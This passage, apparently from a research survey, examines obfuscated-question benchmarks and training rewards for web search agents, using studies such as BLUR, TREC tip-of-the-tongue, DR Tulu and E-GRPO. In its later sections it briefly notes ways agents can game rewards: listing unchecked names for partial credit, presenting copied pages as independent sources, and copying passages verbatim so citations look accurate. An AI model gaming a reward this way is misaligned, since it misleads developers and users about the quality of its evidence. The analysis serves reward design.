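The solver of an inverted question can usually rule out a candidate that fails a clue. Someone searching for a half-remembered film may eliminate the right one this way, because a detail they remember may be wrong.

In the painter example, the question with eight vague clues had a 95% chance of a unique answer. If one clue could be false, the solver also has to consider painters who fit only seven. About 1.5 others would do so by chance, so the chance that the right painter has no rival falls to about 21%. With the original four exact clues, allowing for a false one raises the expected number of rivals only to about 0.1, but people who have forgotten a name rarely remember four exact facts.

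When a request fits three candidates, the person who made it can look at them and recognise the one they meant. An automatic grader would mark the other two wrong, even though nothing in the request favours the right one. Having people check the answers would avoid this, but it would give up the easy marking that makes inverted questions attractive.

#### Requests from test participants

Besides studying old posts, researchers have collected new requests of this kind. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared tasks, has had a tip-of-the-tongue track since 2023. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track* (Arguello, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set with 150 requests from assessors at NIST, the US standards agency. The assessors looked at pictures of celebrities, landmarks and films. When they recognised something but couldn't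 name it, they wrote a request for its name.

One assessor described an actor who had recently been in television commercials "for casinos maybe". The assessor also remembered him as one of two men on a talk show with several women, and was "pretty sure" the show wasn't Whoopi Goldberg's. The actor was Jerry O'Connell. An inverted question about him would more likely give the year of a role, and it wouldn't express doubt about its own clues.

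CH-Wang, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections*, collected 573 requests for a benchmark called BLUR. Annotators wrote about things whose names they had struggled to recall, then tracked down the answers. A second person tried to identify each item from the request alone. When that person failed, the request stayed in the benchmark only if they could explain their mistake after seeing the answer.

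One of these requests closely resembles an inverted question. It asks for a 2017 book whose cover shows a snowman looking over some mountains and whose author also co-wrote *Conversaciones para Triunfar*. The answer is *Hho the Snowman: The Great Journey*. The request is far easier to search than a well-obfuscated question would be, because it gives the other book's exact title.

People scored 98% on BLUR, compared with 30% on the BrowseComp questions in *LiveBrowseComp*. BLUR's figure is high partly because its selection process removed requests that a second person couldn't understand. BrowseComp's writers reworked questions that someone solved within ten minutes, whereas BLUR has a category for requests that people resolved that quickly. The best system scored about 56% on BLUR, but the systems tested date from around the end of 2024, so this is weak evidence of how current agents would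 perform.

Tip-of-the-tongue requests therefore resemble inverted questions more in format than in content. People sometimes need to find one name from scattered clues, but they seldom have a dozen clues that are all true and documented.

### How real and synthetic queries differ

Ordinary search queries are much shorter than either. Pezzuti and colleagues give an average of 6.4 words for queries in MS MARCO, a dataset taken from Microsoft's Bing search engine, and 15.7 for questions in HotpotQA. The football question in *WebExplorer* still had nearly 80 words after rewriting shortened it. A long question can be realistic, since the film posts average eight sentences, but an agent that does well on long descriptions may handle a three-word query badly.

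Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, measured the effect of such differences on a chatbot at Warsaw University of Technology. The chatbot answers questions from a fixed set of university documents, which is much simpler than searching the web. They generated 1,851 questions from the documents with Google's Gemini Notebook, and surveyed 89 students to collect 322 questions that the students had recently needed to answer.

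| Measure | Synthetic | From students |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share from the three most common source pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single page to check the answer against | 0% | 49% |
| Right page in the top five, dense search | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Right page in the top five, hybrid search | 89.6% | 52.7% |

The students wrote queries such as "Timetable?", while the generator produced full sentences about administrative conditions. Nearly half of the students' questions couldn't be checked against one fixed page, because they were too ambiguous or depended on personal circumstances or live information. A generator that starts from documents can't easily produce such questions. Writing inverted questions excludes them by design, since the author needs a source for each answer.

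The two search methods in the table use the same software. Dense search compares the meaning of texts, and hybrid search also matches exact words. Hybrid search was 4.7 points better on synthetic questions but 1.8 points worse on the students' questions, and took 1.7 times as long. It is safer to say that hybrid search lost its advantage on the students' questions than that the ranking inverted, as Kucia and Gawlik say. Only 165 of those questions had a page to find. Hybrid search found the page for 87 of them and dense search for 90, a difference that could easily be chance.

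A program that ignored the students' questions and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5%, the same as the best search method. Real queries cluster so heavily on a few pages that a high score on them may not require much searching. The students were also answering a survey rather than using a chatbot, and Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that survey fatigue may have made the questions shorter.

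### What users of search agents asked for

*SearchArt* (2026) describes how a team at Huawei Cloud put a search agent online and invited people to submit everyday questions. The requests were often open-ended and tied to a decision. Users left some preferences unstated, wanted recent information, and cared about several goals at once.

In one example, a user who programs, works on spreadsheets and occasionally plays games asks whether to replace two 27-inch 4K monitors with a single 32-inch one. The user wants the answer to consider products released or expected around May 2026. This user needs a recommendation, whereas an inverted question could ask for the name of a particular monitor. Careful advisers could disagree about what to recommend, because the right choice depends on how much desk space matters to the user compared with price.

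The Huawei team then filtered the requests to make training data. Annotators kept requests whose users had been satisfied with the answer, and removed trivial ones and highly subjective ones that lacked verifiable evidence. The team gave the remaining requests as examples to a language model, which wrote more questions in the same style. The team discarded the new questions that an agent answered inconsistently over repeated attempts.

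Each filter makes sense for producing reliable training data, but together they favour questions with a stable, checkable answer, which inverted questions also have. A question about which of two closely matched monitors to buy would tend to fail the consistency check, because there are good arguments for both. The surviving questions may be worded realistically, but their answers are probably more clear-cut than those the original requests called for.

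The Huawei team warns that an agent trained only on questions packed with clues may adapt too closely to that style. The wording of such questions can also reveal how they were written. The classifier for the Korean benchmark separated most machine-written questions from hand-written ones.

#### Tasks based on user requests

MiroMind, which develops the MiroThinker agents, used requests from internal testing to build *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that write reports. To protect privacy, the benchmark contains none of the original requests. Language models replaced the names and rewrote each request as a new task, keeping the overall mix of topics and complexity. MiroMind also generated tasks from current news and web trends rather than from particular user requests. The two sources can be compared on 35 text-only tasks from each.

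Twelve of the 13 systems scored higher on the generated tasks than on those based on user requests, by up to 6.7 points, and Grok scored lower. The average difference was 2.8 points. The MiroMind team suggests that the tasks based on requests are harder because real needs are more ambiguous and involve more specialised language. But the team also assigned difficulty levels when rewriting the requests, and deliberately included contradictions or false premises in the hard tasks. Some of the difference may therefore come from the rewriting.

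The systems rank in much the same order on tasks based on requests as on generated tasks. In the published scores, 69 of the 78 possible pairs of systems are in the same order on both. But MiroMind's own MiroThinker-H1 comes first on the request-based tasks, 1.8 points ahead of OpenAI's agent, which comes first on the generated ones by 0.3 points.

### Whether a test has to be representative

A test can be useful even if nobody would ask its questions. For example, a developer who wants to stop an agent from settling too early on a wrong answer doesn't need a representative sample of user requests.

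Using scores on inverted questions to choose an agent for the public assumes that agents that do better on these questions will also do better on real requests. Researchers could test this by giving the same agents inverted questions and a sample of logged requests, having users judge the answers to the requests, and comparing the two rankings. The rank correlations in *LiveBrowseComp* can't show whether the assumption holds, because both benchmarks compared there consist of inverted questions.

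The most encouraging evidence so far comes from the TREC track. Besides the requests from NIST assessors, its test set had 172 real posts about films and 300 requests that language models wrote from summaries of Wikipedia articles. The models started from the answer, as someone writing an inverted question does. They were told to imitate a hazy memory, perhaps with one or two plausible mistakes.

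Arguello and colleagues ranked the 32 submitted search runs on each group of requests and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of runs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.847 between the real posts and the machine-written requests, so about 92% of pairs came out in the same order. This is high given that the real posts were all about films, while the machine-written requests covered 50 kinds of thing, including clouds and cheeses.

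System rankings based on the NIST assessors' requests agreed less well with those based on the film posts (a tau of 0.703), although people had written both. More of the assessors' requests were easy, and easy requests do little to separate good systems from mediocre ones. Having a person write the questions evidently doesn't guarantee that they will rank systems as real requests do.

The result is weaker support for inverted questions than it first seems. The systems only had to rank Wikipedia articles, not search the web over many steps. Their scores on the main measure ranged from 0 to 0.68, so many pairs of systems were easy to rank. The machine-written requests also imitated the uncertainty and mistakes found in real requests, and inverted questions leave these out. A method that imitates real requests well in one language may not do so in another. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue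 Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026), which produced such requests in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English, reports that the instructions and source texts have to suit the language.

Agreement between scores and user preferences across a wide range of systems is also weak evidence that the two agree among closely matched systems, such as the top four agents on BrowseComp. To justify choosing among those four by score, researchers would need to show that small leads on inverted questions predict which agent users prefer. Small leads are more likely to predict the preferences of someone who has forgotten a film's title than those of someone choosing a monitor, because a good answer about monitors depends partly on working out what the user cares about.

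## What training on inverted questions carries over to

Developers train search agents on inverted questions because a program can grade the answers, but few want an agent that is good only at such questions. They hope practice at long searches will also help with tasks such as filling in a table or writing a report.

### Other tasks with an answer key

Deng and colleagues tested models of three sizes before and after fine-tuning them on trajectories from FORT, their pipeline for questions without shortcuts. They used BrowseComp, BrowseComp-ZH and xbench-DeepSearch, which test long searches, and WideSearch, in which an agent collects many items into a table and is scored on the individual items. The results below are for the largest model, FORT-Searcher-35B, and the teacher it imitated.

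| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 62.9% | 83.3% | 20.4 | 84.4% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 63.2% | 83.6% | 20.4 | 85.3% |
| WideSearch | 62.3% | 74.1% | 11.8 | 79.1% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 82.7% | 87.0% | 4.3 | 84.1% |

The small gain on xbench-DeepSearch is not very informative, because the untrained model was already within 1.4 points of the teacher. On WideSearch, which is more informative, training closed 70% of the gap to the teacher, compared with 95% on BrowseComp. The two smaller models closed about two thirds of the gap on BrowseComp but a quarter or less on WideSearch. Practice at finding one hidden answer evidently helps with collecting many items, but less than it helps with finding another hidden answer.

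Part of this difference comes from the test conditions. Deng and colleagues used context management on the two sets of inverted questions but not on the other two benchmarks. This let an agent that ran out of turns without answering clear its context and start again, up to five times. Without it, training raised BrowseComp scores by 5.3 to 18.9 points across the three model sizes, instead of 17.8 to 21.2, so the gain for at least one model shrank by 12.5 points or more. The gains on BrowseComp-ZH without context management were 16.4 to 25.8 points. Compared with these gains, the WideSearch gains of 4.6 to 11.8 points look less like a sharp drop.

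The students may also have improved by imitating how their much stronger teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, writes queries and reads pages, whatever questions it was working on. To test whether the questions matter, Deng and colleagues kept the teacher, the student model and the number of trajectories (3,000) the same and changed only where the questions came from. Students trained on trajectories from six open datasets scored 55.7% on BrowseComp when the trajectories averaged 30 retrieval calls, and 60.7% when they averaged 100. Students trained on FORT trajectories that also averaged 100 calls scored 63.9%.

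The last difference, 3.2 points, could be chance, since each score comes from a single run. In a second, more convincing test, the team trained one 4-billion-parameter model on questions from the full FORT pipeline and another on questions from a version without six of its controls against shortcuts. The first scored 61.9% on BrowseComp and the second 54.9%. The choice of questions therefore matters even with the same teacher. But both tests measured only BrowseComp, so they don't show that better inverted questions also make an agent better at filling in tables.

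### From short answers to reports

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) argue in *DR Tulu* that training on short, easily checked answers doesn't prepare an agent to write reports. They compared open agents trained mostly on questions with short answers with their own DR Tulu-8B, which also trained on questions that need long answers.

Of the four benchmarks used, SQAv2 and ResearchQA ask for syntheses of scientific literature, HealthBench covers medical questions, and DeepResearchBench covers general topics. Language models grade the reports, mostly against lists of criteria. HealthBench subtracts points for harmful statements, so its scores can be negative.

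| Model | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher-7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 |
| Search-R1-7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 | 31.9 |
| WebExplorer-8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu-8B, fine-tuned only | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
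| DR Tulu-8B, final | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

DR Tulu-8B scores slightly higher on average than OpenAI's Deep Research, which averages 64.9. It also beats Tongyi DeepResearch, a much larger model, by an average of 15.6 points, but most of that lead comes from citations. The SQAv2 score is the average of two measures of content and two of citation quality, and the older open agents, including Tongyi, score zero on both citation measures because they don't output citations. Those two measures account for 40.5 points of DR Tulu's 41.8-point lead over Tongyi on that benchmark. If SQAv2 counted only content, DR Tulu's average lead over Tongyi would be 5.8 points.

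It is fair to penalize reports that lack citations, but the penalty doesn't show that the older agents were bad at finding or explaining information.

The table contains some evidence that training on inverted questions helps with reports. WebExplorer-8B's developers trained it on the questions they had made harder by removing details. It scored well above Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model of the same size, on the three benchmarks that don't depend on citations. Some of the difference may be because Qwen3-8B used the search tools badly. It did better when Shao and colleagues gave it ten search results and asked for an answer, scoring 16.5 on HealthBench, 56.1 on ResearchQA and 33.3 on DeepResearchBench. WebExplorer-8B still beat all three scores, although it used different search software.

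ASearcher also trained on questions with deliberately obscured clues, but it did worse than Qwen3-8B on every benchmark. One reason may be that an agent trained on short answers keeps giving them. If an agent answers a research question in a few sentences, a grader can't tell how much it found. WebThinker, another open agent, averaged 28.9 in its normal mode and 50.2 when a fixed program guided it through writing a report, and its answers on SQAv2 were about 48 times as long in report mode.

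#### Changing only the training questions

The comparison between DR Tulu and the other agents doesn't isolate the effect of the training questions, because the models also differ in size, starting point, teacher, reward and search tools. Shao and colleagues also ran a more controlled test, in which they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their long questions alone, their short questions alone, or both.

The model did much worse on all the report benchmarks when it trained only on short questions. Training only on long questions left its report scores almost unchanged but clearly lowered its score on 2Wiki, a set of multi-hop questions about Wikipedia. Shao and colleagues conclude that short questions alone don't reliably prepare a model for open-ended research.

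This is good evidence about short and long answers but weaker evidence about inverted questions. The short-answer questions came from sets such as HotpotQA and TaskCraft and from synthetic questions about facts, and most are probably far easier to search for than BrowseComp's. The long-answer questions were real requests from users of search systems, so the two groups differed in origin as well as answer length. A better test would pair each inverted question with a research task written from the same facts.

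Training on long-answer questions carried over to short-answer ones better than the reverse. DR Tulu was fine-tuned on both kinds, then trained with reinforcement learning on long-answer questions only. Its average on three sets of short-answer questions still rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, mostly because its WebWalkerQA score rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. The model had already practised short answers during fine-tuning, so the reinforcement learning may have improved its searching without having to teach it the format.

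### Credit for a near miss

An answer-only reward depends only on an agent's final answer. An agent that works out the painter's academy and exhibiting group but names the wrong member gets zero, the same as an agent that identified neither.

The names behind the vague descriptions provide the information needed to tell these failures apart. Pipelines that build evidence graphs already have these names but normally discard them after writing the question. In *Repurposing Synthetic Data*, Zhao and colleagues kept them and gave agents partial credit for finding them.

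They first checked that an agent is more likely to find the answer when it finds more of the hidden names. A WebSailor agent tried each question eight times. Its successful attempts mentioned a larger share of the hidden names than its failed ones on 1,939 questions, and a smaller share on 487.

Their method, E-GRPO, still gives a correct answer a reward of 1. For a wrong answer, it counts the hidden names that appear in the agent's reasoning and divides by the highest count among all attempts at that question. The reward is this fraction times α, which limits the partial credit. An attempt that breaks the required format or runs too long gets zero.

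Suppose α = 0.3 and four attempts at the painter question all fail, but mention four, two, two and none of the hidden names. Their rewards are 0.3, 0.15, 0.15 and 0. Under an answer-only reward, all four would get zero, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Zhao and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 11,000 *WebSailor* samples. To compare the two rewards, they then trained each model on the same 1,000 synthetic questions, using one reward or the other.

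| Benchmark | 7B, answer-only | 7B, partial credit | 30B, answer-only | 30B, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 6.3% | 9.3% | 12.3% | 12.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 17.5% | 18.1% | 25.7% | 26.4% |
| GAIA | 33.0% | 36.9% | 47.6% | 48.5% |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 40.7% | 42.0% | 45.3% | 46.7% |

Models trained with partial credit scored higher in all eight comparisons, but most of the differences are small. Even the 3.9-point gain on GAIA is only about four of its 103 questions. The clearest improvement is on BrowseComp for the smaller model, which rarely found a complete answer and so had the most to gain from credit for near misses. The 30B model also made fewer tool calls during training with partial credit.

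In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7B model to search a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and the training also helped somewhat on the live web. There, the model averaged 64.7% on seven sets of simpler questions before reinforcement learning, 66.2% after training with the answer-only reward and 67.8% after training with partial credit.

The method counts only exact matches, so an agent that uses an alternative spelling of the academy's name gets no credit. An agent could also get credit by listing likely names in its reasoning without checking them. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered most scores. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the bonus distracting the model from answering correctly.

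Partial credit also favours the route the question's author had in mind. An agent that takes a different but sensible route and fails at the end may mention none of the hidden names, and so get no credit. Because partial credit applies only to wrong answers, it doesn't distinguish a correct answer the agent verified from a lucky guess.

### Right answers with weak evidence

In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) look at correct answers that rest on poor evidence. They give four example answers to one question. All four name the correct year, 1945, so a reward that checks only the answer gives each of them 1. The first cites two independent sources. The second cites three pages that all go back to the same original. The third ignores a source that disagrees, and the fourth cites one as if it agreed.

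The second kind of answer, which the researchers call false corroboration, was common. They examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had all passed an automatic check against a known answer. In 33.2% of them, several cited pages traced back to one original source. For the invented painter, three websites might give the same date of death because they all copied one museum's biography. A reader who saw three citations would be more confident than the evidence justified.

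To measure this, the researchers check each answer in up to six steps, using the question, the retrieved documents and the citations. The first step an answer fails determines its label.

| Label | What the answer fails to do | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cite a relevant document for its main claim | 0 |
| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim | 0.17 |
| 3 | Use sources that are independent of one another | 0.33 |
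| 4 | Notice a conflict between sources | 0.50 |
| 5 | Summarise agreement fairly, or attribute each side of a conflict | 0.67 |
| 6 | Weigh the conflicting sources by authority, date and consistency | 0.83 |
| 7 | Nothing, because it passes every step that applies | 1 |

Few natural answers reach the later steps, so the team made its own examples. It took real questions and search results, added documents where it needed a conflict or an independent source, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen step. Language models and human experts checked the examples, and the 1,160 that remained became a benchmark. The team also trained a small grading model (4 billion parameters) on separate examples, and it labeled 83.9% of the benchmark correctly.

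They then used this grader as the only reward for training another model, Qwen3-8B. The model received a question and a fixed set of documents and wrote an answer, without being able to search. On 512 such cases, its average label rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers labelled 5 or higher rose from 19.1% to 40.2%. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assigned these labels, so the improvement isn't limited to scores from the grader used in training.

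A model can therefore learn to handle evidence better when the reward depends on how well it does so. But the experiment didn't test whether an agent would learn to look for independent sources, because the documents were fixed. The reward also didn't depend on whether the answer was true, so a developer would have to combine it with an ordinary check against an answer key.

The order of the labels also has odd consequences. An answer that cites one authoritative source, such as a company's official filing, can't get more than 0.17, while one that overlooks a direct contradiction between its sources gets 0.50. If every retrieved document comes from the same original, no honest answer can get a label above 3. A model might then learn to present copies as independent sources. The researchers recognise this danger and separately examine cases where the label is higher than the documents allow.

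### Training on a mixture of tasks

Some developers keep short questions in the training set and add open-ended tasks. DR Tulu's fine-tuning data contained 16,000 GPT-5 trajectories covering both kinds. Shao and colleagues could discard trajectories with wrong answers to the short questions. For the open-ended tasks, which had no answer key, they could check only that the trajectories followed the required format.

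The reinforcement learning stage replaced the answer key with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for each question. A language model gives a report 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion. The report's score is the weighted sum of these marks divided by the sum of the positive weights.

For example, a request for a report on the painter's exhibiting group might have these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
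|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why the group dissolved | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Compares two accounts of its finances | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gives a source for the list of members | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Presents a disputed date as certain | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The contributions add up to 3 and the positive weights to 6, so the report scores 0.5. A reward that checks only the final answer measures none of these criteria.

A fixed list of criteria can miss unanticipated strengths and faults. During training, a language model therefore compares several reports on the same question and writes new criteria for those the list doesn't cover. One such fault was copying passages from sources word for word to make the citations look accurate. The program drops new criteria on which all the reports score the same, and keeps at most five of the rest. These additions improved the average score by up to 2 points over a fixed list.

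The full reinforcement learning stage raised DR Tulu's average on the report benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, with gains on all four. But training with rubrics doesn't automatically carry over to other reports either. In a shorter experiment, Shao and colleagues used fixed rubrics and only scientific questions. With the best rubrics, the SQAv2 score rose by 9.4 points, but HealthBench rose by only 0.4, DeepResearchBench fell by 0.1, and ResearchQA, which is also about scientific literature, fell by 1.7. The full run's broader gains may come largely from its wider range of questions, although it also lasted eight times as long.

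The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese AI developer StepFun, makes a similar case for mixed training. StepFun argues that "search is not research", and that agents tuned to multi-hop questions learn to collect scattered facts efficiently but not to build an argument from them. It still trains its own 32-billion-parameter model on many such questions. It builds some of them from knowledge graphs with deliberately vague clues, and removes any that a similar model without special search training can solve. It then adds open-ended tasks that require a plan, cross-checked evidence and a report with citations.

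StepFun also uses rubrics for reinforcement learning, but it gives no credit for a criterion that a report only partly meets. It found that strong models and human experts disagreed most often about these partial cases, which made the reward unreliable. It counts a partial fault, however, as a full one.

The finished model scored 61.42 on ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research tasks with 20 to 43 expert-written criteria each. StepFun describes this score as comparable to those of OpenAI's and Google's research agents. The model was also trained on planning, summarising and correcting errors, so the score doesn't show how much the open-ended tasks helped.

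StepFun also writes many of its research tasks backwards. For training in planning, a language model reads the title and abstract of a finished report and infers a request that could have led to it. For reinforcement learning, a model drafts a hidden summary of a task and its rubric, then writes the request to fit the rubric. A developer can therefore write a task backwards without reducing it to a single short answer.

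But marking becomes much more expensive. StepFun found that using a large model to check every report against dozens of criteria would cost too much, so it trained a smaller model to mark them. DR Tulu's final reinforcement learning run took 70 days and about 27,000 GPU hours, compared with 136 GPU hours for fine-tuning. The team couldn't speed up the run with more hardware because calls to outside services were limited.
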